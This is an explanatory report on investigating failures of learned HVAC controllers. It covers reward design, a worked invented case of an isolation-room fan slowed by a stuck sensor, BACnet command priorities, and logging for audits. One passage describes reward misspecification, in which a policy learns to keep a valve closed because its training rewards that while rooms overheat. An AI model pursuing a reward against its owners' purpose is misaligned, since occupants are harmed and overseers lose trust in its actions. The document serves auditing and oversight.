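# Explaining and auditing a learned building controller after an unexplained failure

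## Learned controllers in buildings where a failure can injure people

A learned building controller is software that runs part of a building's heating, cooling or ventilation by a rule learned from recorded data or by trial and error, rather than one written by an engineer. Owners install these controllers mainly to save energy. But in some buildings the same fans, valves and dampers also protect people by keeping infectious air inside a hospital room, fumes inside a laboratory, or smoke out of a staircase. When a learned controller in such a building does something nobody asked for, investigators have to establish what it did, why it did it, and whether the building's staff can trust it again. The rule may be a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with coefficients set by training, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads a control program.

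### From sensor to plant

In a large building, sensors measure temperatures, pressures and flows. A local controller compares one of these measurements with its target value, called the setpoint, and adjusts a valve, damper or fan to reduce the difference. A supervisory layer chooses the setpoints. The chillers, boilers, pumps, fans and ducts are called the plant, and the sensors measure their effect on the building. The building management system is the network of sensors, local controllers and operator screens.

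Most local controllers use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which makes corrections based on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes one arrangement in which valves on the heating and cooling coils hold the supply air at 55 °F (about 13 °C) all year. Choosing that temperature is a supervisory decision, and the local loop only maintains it.

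Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error against a numerical score. In a review, Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues sort its uses in buildings into four classes, all of which leave the physical loop unchanged. The learned controller can tune an existing PID loop, replace that loop, work with a controller that plans ahead using a mathematical model of the building, or choose setpoints and schedules for the controllers below it.

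The number of components an investigator has to check depends on where the learned controller connects to the control system. If it chooses setpoints, a local loop stands between its decision and the fan, and that loop may have failed independently. If it positions the valve directly, the investigator doesn't have to check that loop, but the system has one fewer conventional device that might have softened a bad decision.

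### Policy, observation, action and reward

The *observation* is the set of values a learned controller receives at one moment, and the *action* is what it commands. The *policy* is the learned function from observations to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives the example of a function that takes current conditions in a data centre and returns an airflow setpoint. Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the *reward*.

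The best-documented example comes from trials that DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane ran on the chiller plants of two commercial sites. As Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the observation held 50 values, such as temperatures, flow rates and whether each machine was on. The action was a list of 12 settings, some of them setpoints and some on-off switches. The controller issued a new action every five minutes, and the reward for those five minutes was the plant's energy use with a minus sign in front. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time, written

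E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

For each decision, the controller in these trials sampled about 100,000 candidate actions within fixed bounds. A group of neural networks then predicted, for each candidate, how much energy the plant would use and whether any of 24 monitored quantities would leave its permitted range. The software discarded candidates with a predicted violation and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagreed. Occasionally it instead favoured a candidate on which they disagreed, because trying it would yield useful data. Engineers retrained the networks every day. For a later inquiry, this means that an odd action may have been a deliberate experiment and that the policy changed slightly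 from one day to the next.

The reward is also easy to mistake for the owner's purpose. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that sets chilled-water valves in a hotel, with a reward that combines comfort and energy use. The reward includes no bonus for using less energy than a target, because with such a bonus a closed valve would keep earning reward while the rooms overheated. A policy that learned to keep the valve closed would be doing what its training rewarded, but not what a hotel manager would want.

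In conventional supervisory control, the counterpart to the learned policy is the sequence of operations, a set of written rules for when to start each machine and what setpoint to give it. Written logic can be complicated. For example, one constraint in the chiller trials nested several minimums and maximums and mixed live measurements with values the facility manager had picked. An engineer can still work through it, find the branch that applied at a given minute, and ask the person who wrote it what it was for.

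An engineer can print every coefficient of a neural network and repeat every multiplication, but still won't find a line that corresponds to "slow the fan when power is expensive". Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues, in *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, treat this opacity as a reason why operators hesitate to adopt learned control. They propose running the trained policy in a simulator, averaging its actions over blocks of time, and giving the building the resulting timetable. Blocks of up to eight hours reduced performance only slightly, but the test favoured the timetables because each was run on the same simulated fortnight that had produced it. A timetable also cannot respond to sensors, which is a serious drawback for a room whose safety depends on a pressure reading.

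### Where ventilation and cooling protect people

Most faults in building control make somebody too hot or too cold, and that person complains. A few functions are different.

An airborne-infection isolation room holds a patient whose breath may carry disease. The exhaust fan removes more air than the supply system provides, which keeps the room's pressure slightly below the corridor's, so air leaks inwards around the door. If the pressure difference reverses, air flows from the room into the corridor and can expose people there. Laboratories use the same method to contain toxic vapours and cultured pathogens. Mechanical smoke control uses fans and dampers to extract smoke or keep it out of escape routes. The system may stand idle for years, so a fault can stay hidden until there is a fire, and the right fan command during a fire may be the opposite of the right one in normal operation.

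A failure in data-centre cooling can harm people indirectly. Servers that lose cooling overheat and shut down, which endangers people who depend on the services they run, such as a hospital's records or an emergency dispatch system. Meta warns that a policy trained by online reinforcement learning, which learns while it operates the plant, could breach service requirements and even cause "thermal unsafety".

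The pressure-controlled rooms are awkward for a controller whose training rewards low energy use, for two reasons. First, the pressure margin is too small for anyone to feel. The limit in the hospital case below is 2.5 pascals (Pa), about the pressure under a quarter of a millimetre of water. Second, saving energy pushes the room towards danger, because an exhaust fan uses less energy when it slows down.

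### How far learned control has got

From 2016, a learned system in Google's data centres recommended cooling settings that human operators could accept or refuse. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the savings at around 40 per cent of cooling energy, but *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that later researchers criticised this figure because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. In 2018 Google let the software act directly. Gamble and Gao explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predicted the effect of possible actions, and the local control system checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could take back control at any time.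 Gamble and Gao report that, by the company's own measurement, the improvement over past performance rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months.

The trials of Luo and colleagues are better evidence because they compared the learned controller directly with Trane's written sequence. The two ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site, and the analysis compared only hours with similar weather and load. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. The developers ran the test themselves and changed the software during it, so part of the gain over time may come from those fixes.

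*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as real use of reinforcement learning, but notes that two live experiments are not a broad rollout. It does not count Google's data centres until a public primary source shows that the controller there used reinforcement learning and not some other form of predictive control. Luo and colleagues provide some of that evidence, writing that their core algorithm resembles the one in Google's data centres. The label matters little to an investigator, because both systems acted on predictions learned from data and their actions would be difficult to explain for the same reason.

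Field measurements from 2025 and 2026 are fewer than the publicity suggests. The largest comes from a production data centre, where Zhan et al. (2025) let a policy trained on past records control the air-cooling units for a total of 2,000 hours (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*). They report energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent and no violation of safety or operating constraints. In a smaller test, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a learned controller for one month and a conventional planning controller for another in a single occupied house (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*).

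A "deployment" can stop short of control, as in the hotel system of Ali and colleagues. Since 19 September 2026, their policy has received live data from 104 air-conditioning units and computed a valve position for each every five minutes, but software only logs these commands and never executes them. Engineers call this shadow mode. *LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulated test bed for liquid cooling in data centres, places it between hardware testing and limited live control on the path to production. Ali and colleagues state that they have not yet established any effect on comfort or energy in a real building. A broken meter kept them from computing the energy part of the result.

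Vendors claim much more. Phaidra, a company that sells learned control for data centres, reports that its liquid-cooling software improved after several hours of live learning on a production system "without human intervention". According to the page for *Semantic Blindness*, a conference talk by Singh and Levstik, two of its staff, the company found in its own measurements that the temperature overshoot during sudden jumps in load was 75 to 80 per cent less than with well-tuned PID control. It was also extending the product across the liquid-cooled machines of CoreWeave, a cloud-computing firm, according to the same page. If those accounts are right, a policy that can change while it runs already controls cooling that other businesses depend on.

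In October 2026 Honeywell introduced Forge Cognition, a platform with manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) lists pilots at sites including a Dubai hotel, a Singapore shopping mall and Vanderbilt University, but gives no measured results. The MIT Office of Sustainability reports summer energy savings of 10 to 70 per cent from AI control in one campus building, a range too wide to be much help in predicting savings in another building.

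The only hospital example in this material comes from R-Zero, a San Francisco company whose software adjusts ventilation and temperature setpoints according to how many people are in a building. *As AI Stresses the Grid, R-Zero Looks to Reduce HVAC Use* (Russo, 2026) describes the company's internal study of a 521,000-square-foot facility at a Bay Area children's hospital system. The study reported 30 per cent less energy use for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and 23,000 kilowatt-hours saved. These figures imply a baseline of about 77,000 kilowatt-hours, or 0.15 per square foot. That is far too little for a year of hospital ventilation, so the measurement must cover a short period or a small part of the building. Russo gives figures for energy, airflow and comfort, but not for room pressure.

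A release from R-Zero (2026) identifies the hospital it worked with as Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford, but describes the company's healthcare market as "non-clinical" facilities. It does not specify whether the software's control rule is learned or written by hand. Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026) reports 5.5 million square feet of newly signed floor space in about three months, though signing does not mean the software already controls that space.

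Much of the research has been tested only in simulation. In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Boitel and Zhang (2026) trained a policy that uses occupancy, weather and the electricity price to make small adjustments to a thermostat setpoint, while a PID loop handles the rest of the control. In a simulated three-zone building, it reduced a combined measure of energy use, discomfort and equipment strain by 67.9 per cent compared with a constant setpoint. They leave tests in real buildings to future work. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports the same problem in data centers, where evidence from deployment lags behind the development of algorithms.

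Of the four protective functions, these works describe learned control only for data-centre cooling, not for isolation rooms, containment laboratories or smoke-control systems. Products that adjust ventilation across a whole hospital make such control more likely, since an entry in a configuration file may be all that separates a clinical room from an office.

### Public failures

A short search found no public investigation of an unexplained failure by a learned controller in a building, but it was too brief to show that no such failure has happened. Few learned controllers have directly controlled building equipment, which would keep the number of failures low, and an owner whose controller fails can switch off the software without telling anyone.

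Developers have published a few scattered faults that they caught themselves. At one stage in the hotel system, the status field for 78 of 104 units showed the learned controller as active while the software was withholding its commands. Tests found the mismatch before it reached production. An investigator who trusted that field would have blamed the policy for actions it never took. The policy's commands also swung between the valve's two extremes on one class of unit that was absent from its training.

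Luo and colleagues found that their networks' predictions often did not change when the proposed action changed. The historical data came from a written control sequence that had issued many of the same commands throughout, so the networks had learned to predict from the state of the plant alone. A standard accuracy score did not reveal the problem because the predictions fitted the old data well. Sensors also drifted. When only one chiller is running, the thermometer at its outlet and the one in the shared pipe should agree, but their readings diverged over time until a recalibration made them jump.

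Investigations of failed vehicles, software agents and conventional building controls provide some of the missing evidence, but none of these systems is a learned building controller.

### An invented case: the isolation room

The following case is invented, and its numbers are simple enough to check by hand. A hospital has an isolation room that must stay at least 2.5 Pa below the corridor. Suction here means corridor pressure minus room pressure, so the room is safe when suction is 2.5 Pa or more. Every five minutes a learned controller sets the speed of the exhaust fan, u, in per cent:

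u = 80 − 6 × max(0, m − 5) − 8 × h

The observation consists of m, the suction in Pa that the pressure sensor reports, and h, which is 1 when electricity is expensive and 0 otherwise. The policy runs the fan at 80 per cent, but subtracts 6 percentage points for each pascal of measured suction above 5 Pa and another 8 when electricity is expensive. Its action is a setpoint, which a local controller on the fan holds.

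The room itself obeys a second equation:

true suction = 5 − 0.25 × (80 − u)

Suction in the room falls by a quarter of a pascal for each percentage point of fan speed below 80 per cent, so the room meets its requirement as long as the fan runs at 70 per cent or more. It always does when the sensor is working. High electricity prices alone slow the fan to 72 per cent, which leaves 3 Pa of suction, half a pascal above the minimum.

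At 02:10 the sensor is stuck at 9 Pa and electricity is expensive. The reading is 4 Pa above 5 Pa, which lowers the fan speed by 24 percentage points, and the price lowers it by another 8. The fan drops from 80 to 48 per cent, and true suction falls from 5 Pa to −3 Pa. The room's pressure is now 3 Pa above the corridor's, so air leaks out of the patient's room.

| Situation | Sensor reading m (Pa) | h | Fan speed u (%) | True suction (Pa) |
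|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity cheap, sensor working | 5 | 0 | 80 | 5 |
| Electricity dear, sensor working | 3 | 1 | 72 | 3 |
| 02:10, electricity dear, sensor stuck | 9 | 1 | 48 | −3 |

At 02:10 the sensor reads 9 Pa of suction, more than three times what the room needs. That reading is impossible in this simplified room, because the fan never runs above 80 per cent and true suction therefore never exceeds 5 Pa. The part of the policy that caused most of the damage responds only to readings that the room cannot produce.

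All of this is clear from the two equations, but the hospital's investigators do not have the first one, because the formula for u stands in for a neural network they cannot read.

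## What it means for an action to be unauthorised

At 02:10 the learned controller slowed the isolation-room fan to 48 per cent. Staff who say nobody authorised this could mean four things, and each requires different evidence.

An action is *unordered* if no person gave an instruction for it. It is *out of limits* if it broke a configured bound, such as a minimum fan speed. It is *unapproved* if it came from a model version that nobody had accepted for use, or through an access right that nobody had granted. It is *contrary to purpose* if it stayed within every permission but defeated the reason for having the equipment. Investigators can check orders, limits and approvals against records. To judge purpose, they also need to know what the equipment was for and what physically happened.

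Hospital staff had set the controller to choose the fan's speed every five minutes, so its choice of 48 per cent followed from a standing order, even though nobody typed in that figure. If the lack of a specific instruction made this speed unordered, every other speed the controller has chosen would be unordered too, including the harmless ones.

The hospital had configured no minimum fan speed, so running the fan at 48 per cent broke no limit. A limit on room pressure would not have helped if it relied on the same sensor, which was stuck at a safe-looking 9 Pa. The hospital had also approved this version of the policy and its access to the fan. The remaining ground for calling the action unauthorised is the fan's purpose, which is to keep infectious air inside the room. At 48 per cent, the fan let that air out.

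An action can be unauthorised in one sense and proper in the others. A technician who orders the fan to run above its configured maximum during an outbreak breaks a limit but serves the purpose. If an engineer loads an untested version of the controller that happens to run the fan well, all its actions are unapproved but harmless.

### Whether delegation covers everything the policy may do

The controller makes 288 decisions a day, and the hospital gave it control of the fan so that nobody would have to approve them one by one. That does not mean the hospital authorised all of them in advance.

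The best argument for that conclusion is that people need to know, when an action happens, whether it is authorised. If permission depended on the outcome, neither an operator nor a software check could have determined at 02:10 whether 48 per cent was allowed. The hospital could also take credit for the energy savings from good decisions and disown the bad ones afterwards. If it wanted a minimum speed, it could have configured one. Engineers already treat hand-written control programs this way. When a program's action is within its permissions but unwise, they call it a bug, not an unauthorised action.

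The best argument that the action was unauthorised is that approval extends only as far as the approver's knowledge. An engineer who approves a written sequence can see from the text what it will do when the sensor reads 9 Pa. The hospital could not read the policy, so it relied on tests and a description. Ordinary tests with a working sensor would not have shown how the policy responds to 9 Pa. The hospital approved a controller that would save energy while keeping the room safe, and nobody there knew that the policy would slow the fan sharply on an impossible reading. Similarly, a human employee with permission to set the fan would not be entitled to expose the corridor, even if no rule mentioned doing so.

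The argument from knowledge is the stronger one where people's safety is at stake, but it shows that the hospital's approval was defective, not that the controller exceeded its permissions. An inquiry that finds the action permitted therefore still has to ask why the tests missed the behaviour, why there was no minimum speed, and whether the reward encouraged the wrong thing. Legal responsibility is a separate matter.

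The parties can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing down what they are delegating. In their guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning computer systems that control physical equipment, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) tell owners to define roles and responsibilities with the AI system's manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator. They also warn that people who cannot follow a model's decisions will struggle to correct its errors or audit it properly.

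### Who issued the command

Several people and programs can usually set the same fan, so investigators have to confirm that the policy issued the command before they examine the policy. The OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* lists a schedule program, a facility manager and a service technician as typical competing sources.

Many buildings settle such conflicts through BACnet, a communication standard for building automation. In BACnet, a fan speed has a *present value*, the value now in force, and a list of 16 numbered slots called the priority array. A person or program sends a value with a priority from 1 (highest) to 16 (lowest), and the device stores the value in the matching slot. The device then uses the value in the highest-priority slot that isn't empty. To withdraw a command, the sender writes an empty value to the same slot, which BACnet calls relinquishing. If every slot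 is empty, the device uses a preset default.

Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* lists the intended uses of the priority levels. Levels 1 and 2 are for manual and automatic life safety, level 5 is for critical equipment control, level 6 enforces minimum running and stopping times, and level 8 is for a manual operator. A command without a priority goes to level 16.

*Changing the BACnet Present Value*, by Chipkin, a company that sells BACnet tools, gives a worked example using two of the slots. The numbers in the example could be fan speeds in per cent.

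| Step | Event | Slot 5 | Slot 8 | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Device starts with a default of 50 | empty | empty | 50 |
| 2 | Write 45 at priority 5 | 45 | empty | 45 |
| 3 | Write 70 at priority 8 | 45 | 70 | 45 |
| 4 | Relinquish priority 5 | empty | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | Write 80 at priority 8 | empty | 80 | 80 |
| 6 | Relinquish priority 8 | empty | empty | 50 |

At step 3 the device accepts a command and the fan does not respond. At step 4 the fan speeds up although nobody has just asked for a higher speed. By step 6 three different commands have controlled the fan, but the present value is back at 50 and doesn't show this. A trend log that recorded values often enough might show the speeds, but not who sent the commands.

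The priority number is weak evidence of who sent a command. Chipkin notes that each site decides how to use the levels, and Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* explains that users can command any level their privileges allow. An installer could configure a learned controller to write at level 8, where its commands would look like an operator's. When two senders use the same level, the later value replaces the earlier one. If a learned controller and a schedule both omit the priority, they would keep overwriting each other in slot 16. Some values have no priority array, so any new command replaces the old value.

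In 2008 a reader asked Chipkin how to find out who had sent a command. Chipkin replied that BACnet did not require devices to record this and that the company had never seen one that did. The standard now has a Value_Source property, which identifies the source of the command in the winning slot or reads "None" when the default applies. ASHRAE (2024), the engineering society that publishes the standard, quotes this rule in an official interpretation.

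Value_Source can mislead investigators, as a correction by ASHRAE (2020) makes clear. When someone relinquishes a command and an older one takes over, a companion property, Last_Command_Time, gives the time when the newer command was relinquished. At step 4, Value_Source would therefore identify whoever wrote 70, but the time beside it would be that of someone else's action. If the learned controller had written the 70 and a technician had then released an override at priority 5, a hasty reader would blame the controller for the technician's action. Another property, Command_Time_Array, keeps a separate time for each slot. But the matching list of sources holds only the source of the last command at each priority, according to Elipse's *timeValue.valueSourceArray*, so step 5 would erase the record of who wrote 70.

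Value_Source also identifies equipment, not people. According to CODESYS's *UNION_BACNET_VALUE_SOURCE (UNION)*, it contains a network address or a reference to a device or object, and is available only where the object supports the feature. If a learned controller sends its commands through the building management system's server, the source may be that server, which also sends commands from operators and the schedule. Investigators then need the server's login records, which are useful only if each person and program has a separate account.

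Shared accounts and missing logs can hide unauthorised actions. CISA (2025) describes a search for intruders at an American critical-infrastructure organisation, carried out with the US Coast Guard. Many workstations had administrator accounts with identical passwords that never expired and were stored in readable scripts. The computers that staff used for remote access to heating and ventilation systems were not secured well enough for that role. The team found no evidence of an intruder, but this is only weak evidence that there was none, because the workstations did not send their event logs to the central monitoring system and the team could not look for misuse of the shared accounts. A separate, logged identity for an AI system would remove part of this problem.

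Manual overrides can mislead an inquiry for months. An operator's command at level 8 takes priority over commands at levels 9 to 16 until someone relinquishes it, even if nobody remembers why it was issued. Some overrides bypass the network. Cx Associates (2014) describe a cooling plant where an operator responding to a problem had switched a motor's speed drive from "Auto" to "Hand". The motor then ran at constant speed, outside the building management system's control, possibly for months. An investigator of such a plant could find a complete record of commands that the motor never followed. A status record can also mislead, as in the hotel system, where the status field showed the learned controller as active while the software withheld its commands.

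A restart can also destroy the evidence, because in Chipkin's account every slot in the priority array begins empty. utiliVisor's *The Impact of Manual Overrides on Efficiency* reports that a power cut cleared forgotten overrides at one site, after which energy consumption fell by 8 to 25 per cent, depending on the building. These are the vendor's own figures, but they suggest how much old overrides can distort a plant's behaviour. Investigators should copy the priority array and photograph the drive switches before anyone restarts the equipment. *Budget-Friendly Decarbonization*, from ASHE, the American society of hospital engineers, advises staff to record the reason for each override and its duration, which would save investigators much of the work of reconstructing them.

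### Rival explanations

Even a confirmed command from the learned controller does not prove that the policy caused the failure, because six other causes could explain the pressure reversal in the isolation room.

| Explanation | How it could reverse the room's pressure | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | An outsider sends a low fan speed | A command from an unknown address, or a login that no member of staff can explain |
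| Operator | A technician enters a low speed or forgets an old override | A value in the manual-operator slot, or a drive switch in "Hand" |
| Written sequence | A night schedule slows the fan | A matching line in the program, and the same drop on nights when the learned controller was off |
| Faulty sensor | A false reading leads the controller to slow the fan | A second gauge at the door that disagrees with the sensor |
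| Failed actuator | The fan or its drive slows while the command stays high | Motor speed or power that does not match the command |
| Software update | New code changes a unit, a scale or the destination of a command | A change shortly before the first odd action, which disappears when engineers restore the old version |

These explanations can overlap. The isolation room did have a faulty sensor, which a gauge at the door would have exposed. But the faulty sensor does not rule out a fault in the policy, since a better controller would have rejected a reading that was impossible for that room.

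### Three conventional failures

None of the following cases involved a learned controller. They are useful because each had a different one of the listed causes, and the strength of the evidence for the cause varied from case to case.

In 2021 a German engineering firm lost control of the automation it had built for an office building. The system used KNX, a technology common in Europe in which switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers work without a central controller. According to Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021), three-quarters of the devices had lost their programming, and nobody could restore it without a password that the firm did not have. For several weeks, staff had to turn the lights on and off at the circuit breakers.

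The manufacturers considered the devices beyond repair and recommended replacing them, at a cost of more than $100,000, according to investigator Felix Eberstaller's slides (*House of Br1cks*). Trying every possible four-byte password would have taken more than 13 years at about ten attempts a second. Eberstaller's team at Limes Security instead copied the memory of one device whose chip lacked read protection and tried every four-byte sequence in its data section. One sequence unlocked all four sample devices, which came from different manufacturers.

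That shared password is the best evidence of a deliberate act, since a power surge or a faulty batch of hardware would not set the same password on different makes of device. The evidence that the act came from outside is less direct. The system had a port open to the internet, other KNX sites suffered similar lock-outs, and ABB's *Setting or activating the BCU key by a "Cyber Attack"* (2022) warned customers of attacks on installations exposed in this way. But there were no logs or recordings of network traffic, so Eberstaller presents the sequence of events only as a theory, and nobody identified the attackers. The commands were unapproved, because whoever sent them had no right to reprogram the building, but they were not out of limits, because the devices accepted them and the password was a standard security feature.

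At Facebook's data centre in Prineville, Oregon, the cause was a written control sequence. The building cooled its servers with outside air and sprayed water into that air when it was too warm or dry. In late June 2011, as outside conditions changed quickly, an error in the sequence drove the demand for outside air to zero and the dampers closed completely. According to Open Compute Project's *Learning Lessons at the Prineville Data Center* (2011), Facebook's own account, hot, dry exhaust air then recirculated through the building, and the water sprays responded by running at 100 per cent. The air reaching the servers rose above 80 °F (27 °C) and 95 per cent relative humidity. Many servers restarted, and a few shut down when their power supplies failed.

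Engineers found signs of condensation in the failed power supplies and reproduced it in a test chamber. They raised the humidity to 97 per cent and the temperature from 15 to 30 °C in ten minutes. After about six minutes, the surface of one capacitor was colder than the dew point, the temperature at which moisture condenses. A camera inside the unit showed the surface beginning to change at the same moment. The circuit board stayed warm and dry throughout. The engineers concluded that moving air had probably blown droplets onto the board, most likely when maintenance staff increased the airflow to fix the problem.

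The chamber test is good evidence of how the power supplies failed, but not of why the dampers closed. The account attributes the closure to an error in the control sequence without explaining how engineers traced it. Nothing in the account suggests that the sequence exceeded its permissions, so closing the dampers was contrary to purpose, like the fan speed in the isolation room. The remedies included a review of the minimum demand setting to prevent the dampers from closing completely again. The case also shows that ordinary written logic can fail badly when the weather changes in a way its programmers did not allow for.

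In November 2025, a cooling failure at CyrusOne's data centre in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading for more than ten hours on markets run by CME Group, a large derivatives exchange. CyrusOne blamed on-site staff and contractors for not following the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). Carrier Management (2025), citing a confidential report that Bloomberg had reviewed, adds that workers had switched the towers to a cold-weather mode the day before the failure, contrary to protocol, and that rising temperatures then overwhelmed the system. The site was about two decades old and did not automate critical functions.

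Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* classified the event as a mechanical failure and cited coverage of a fault in the chiller plant. Chillers did fail, but CME says they failed after the first repair attempts had made matters worse. The chiller failures resulted from the original mistake, so an inquiry that stopped at them would have chosen the wrong explanation.

Human error is a plausible explanation. According to Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026), failure to follow procedures is the leading driver of outages that involve human error. But the only public evidence is a company statement and press descriptions of an unpublished report. CyrusOne had outsourced the running of roughly 50 North American sites to the property firm Jones Lang LaSalle, so it matters commercially whose staff were at fault. Without the command records or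 the procedure, outsiders cannot check whether the workers ignored a clear instruction or had an unclear one. If CyrusOne's account is right, people ordered the change and broke a limit set in a written procedure rather than in software.

Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne first warned clients at 4:19 a.m. on 27 November, about 12 hours before the outage, and the workers had changed the towers' mode the day before that. An investigator who collected records only from the hour of the failure would have had data about the chillers but no record of the decision that put them under strain.

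## The records an investigation depends on

To reconstruct the isolation-room controller's decision at 02:10, investigators need its inputs, the exact software that turned them into a fan speed, and a record of the command's path to the fan. A building management system keeps some of this information, but facility staff use it to investigate comfort complaints and wasted energy, which doesn't require knowing which version of a neural network was running at a given time.

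### The decision record

A *decision record* is all the data that a system stores about one decision, linked by a single identifying number. A learned controller's decision record needs nine items.

| Item | Isolation room at 02:10 | What it can help rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 9 Pa as the sensor sent it, and the electricity price | A false value that arose after the sensor |
| Preprocessed inputs | m = 9, h = 1 | An error in converting units, filling gaps or classing the price as high |
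| Model and configuration version | Fingerprints of the policy file and its settings | An untested or recently changed version |
| Internal memory | None | An influence from earlier readings |
| Random seed | None | A random choice or a deliberate experiment |
| Proposed action | 48 per cent | Later software that changed the policy's choice |
| Action after limits | 48 per cent, because no limit existed | A limit that altered the command |
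| Command acknowledged by the plant | 48 per cent, in force at the fan | A lost command, or another sender with higher priority |
| Measured effect | Motor at 48 per cent, door gauge at −3 Pa | A failed fan or drive |

The difference between raw and preprocessed inputs matters in this case because a reading stuck at 9 Pa could come from a broken sensor or from software that kept reusing the last value after the sensor stopped sending. Investigators with only the preprocessed value would see 9 Pa either way and might replace a working sensor.

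Internal memory means numbers that a policy carries forward from one decision to the next, such as a running summary of the past hour, so it can respond differently to the same reading at different times. A random seed is the number software starts from when generating a series of random-looking choices, and the same seed always gives the same series. The isolation-room policy uses neither memory nor a seed. For a controller that experiments, like the one in the chiller trials, investigators can use the seed or a note marking each experiment to tell an experiment from a fault.

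An acknowledgement doesn't prove that a write took effect, because a higher-priority command may still be in force. The record should therefore include the present value after the write. The measurement of the write's effect has to come from an instrument that the controller doesn't use.

Ordinary building records cover the start and end of this list better than the middle. A BACnet trend log stores a time, a value and some status flags for one point, either at fixed intervals or when the value changes by a set amount. When its memory fills up, the log either stops recording or overwrites its oldest entries. A BACnet audit log stores reports of operations such as writes, typically with the sending device, the point it changed, the new value, the priority and the time. It can help identify which device sent the value of 48 per cent, but audit reporting is optional and many older devices lack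 it. Neither kind of log normally contains the preprocessed inputs, the model version, the internal memory, the seed or the proposed action, because these exist only inside the learned controller's software. A vendor can publish some of them to the building network as extra points, which trend logs can then store.

Before these products existed, robot ethics researchers in the 2010s proposed a dedicated recorder called an "ethical black box". Modelled on the aircraft flight recorder, it would continuously store a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal states for use after an accident. General standards for AI logging, now in draft, have largely taken over that role.

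### How much storage a full record needs

If the chiller controller, which has 50 inputs and 12 outputs, acts every five minutes, its records would take up roughly 1 gigabyte a year. Each record would hold 50 raw inputs, 50 preprocessed inputs, 12 values at each of three stages (proposed, limited and acknowledged) and, say, 50 readings of the effect. At 8 bytes each, those 186 numbers take up about 1.5 kilobytes. Adding 8 kilobytes for 1,000 numbers of internal memory and half a kilobyte for times, seed and version brings each record to about 10 kilobytes, and the controller would make 105,120 decisions a year.

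Some additions need much more storage. Storing the 12 settings and 25 predictions for each of that controller's 100,000 or so candidate actions, at 4 bytes per number, would take 14.8 megabytes per decision and about 1.6 terabytes a year. An 8-byte seed can replace the stored candidates if the same software regenerates the same candidates from it.

Copies of the model take up more space than the decisions do. If the networks have 10 million coefficients at 4 bytes each, one copy takes 40 megabytes. A vendor that retrains every day and keeps every version would add 14.6 gigabytes a year, which is still cheap to store.

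### Sampling and clock errors

Suppose that on another night the controller slows the fan to 48 per cent at 02:05 and returns it to 80 per cent at 02:10. A trend log that samples every 15 minutes records 80 per cent at both 02:00 and 02:15, so it contains no trace of the five minutes when air leaked out of the patient's room. The log takes 96 samples a day, but the controller makes 288 decisions, so the log misses at least 192 of them.

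Some systems store an average for each interval instead. Between 02:00 and 02:15, the average fan speed was (80 + 48 + 80) / 3, or 69.3 per cent, and the average suction was (5 − 3 + 5) / 3, or 2.3 Pa. An investigator would conclude that the room had fallen slightly short of its 2.5 Pa requirement, when the pressure had actually reversed. Storing the minimum and maximum for each interval would show the drop to 48 per cent.

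Logging a value only when it changes works well for commands, which happen at definite moments, but less well for sensors. A sensor stuck at 9 Pa adds no entries to its log, and neither would a working sensor if the logging software had crashed. Recording an additional sample every hour would let investigators tell the two failures apart.

Clock errors can make an effect appear in the records before its cause. Suppose the vendor's server sends the 48 per cent command at 02:10:00 and the motor slows 20 seconds later, but the building management system's clock is 90 seconds slow. The building's log then puts the slowdown at 02:08:50, which is 70 seconds before the command. An investigator who trusted both clocks would rule out the learned controller and suspect a failing drive or a technician.

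The arithmetic is general. If a fast clock has a positive error and a slow one a negative error, then

recorded gap = true delay + error of the effect's clock − error of the cause's clock

which here gives 20 − 90 − 0 = −70 seconds. When two clocks may differ by as much as 90 seconds, entries less than 90 seconds apart could have happened in either order.

Before anyone corrects the clocks, investigators should record what each one shows beside a reliable reference. Because clocks drift, this measures the error only on the day of the inspection. An event that both systems logged on the night of the failure, such as a dip in the power supply, is better evidence of how far apart their clocks were then. A decision number that is sent with the command and returned with the acknowledgement is better still, since it links the two even if the clocks are wrong. Log entries also need a time zone because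 local times can repeat, as 02:10 does in Germany on the October night when the clocks go back.

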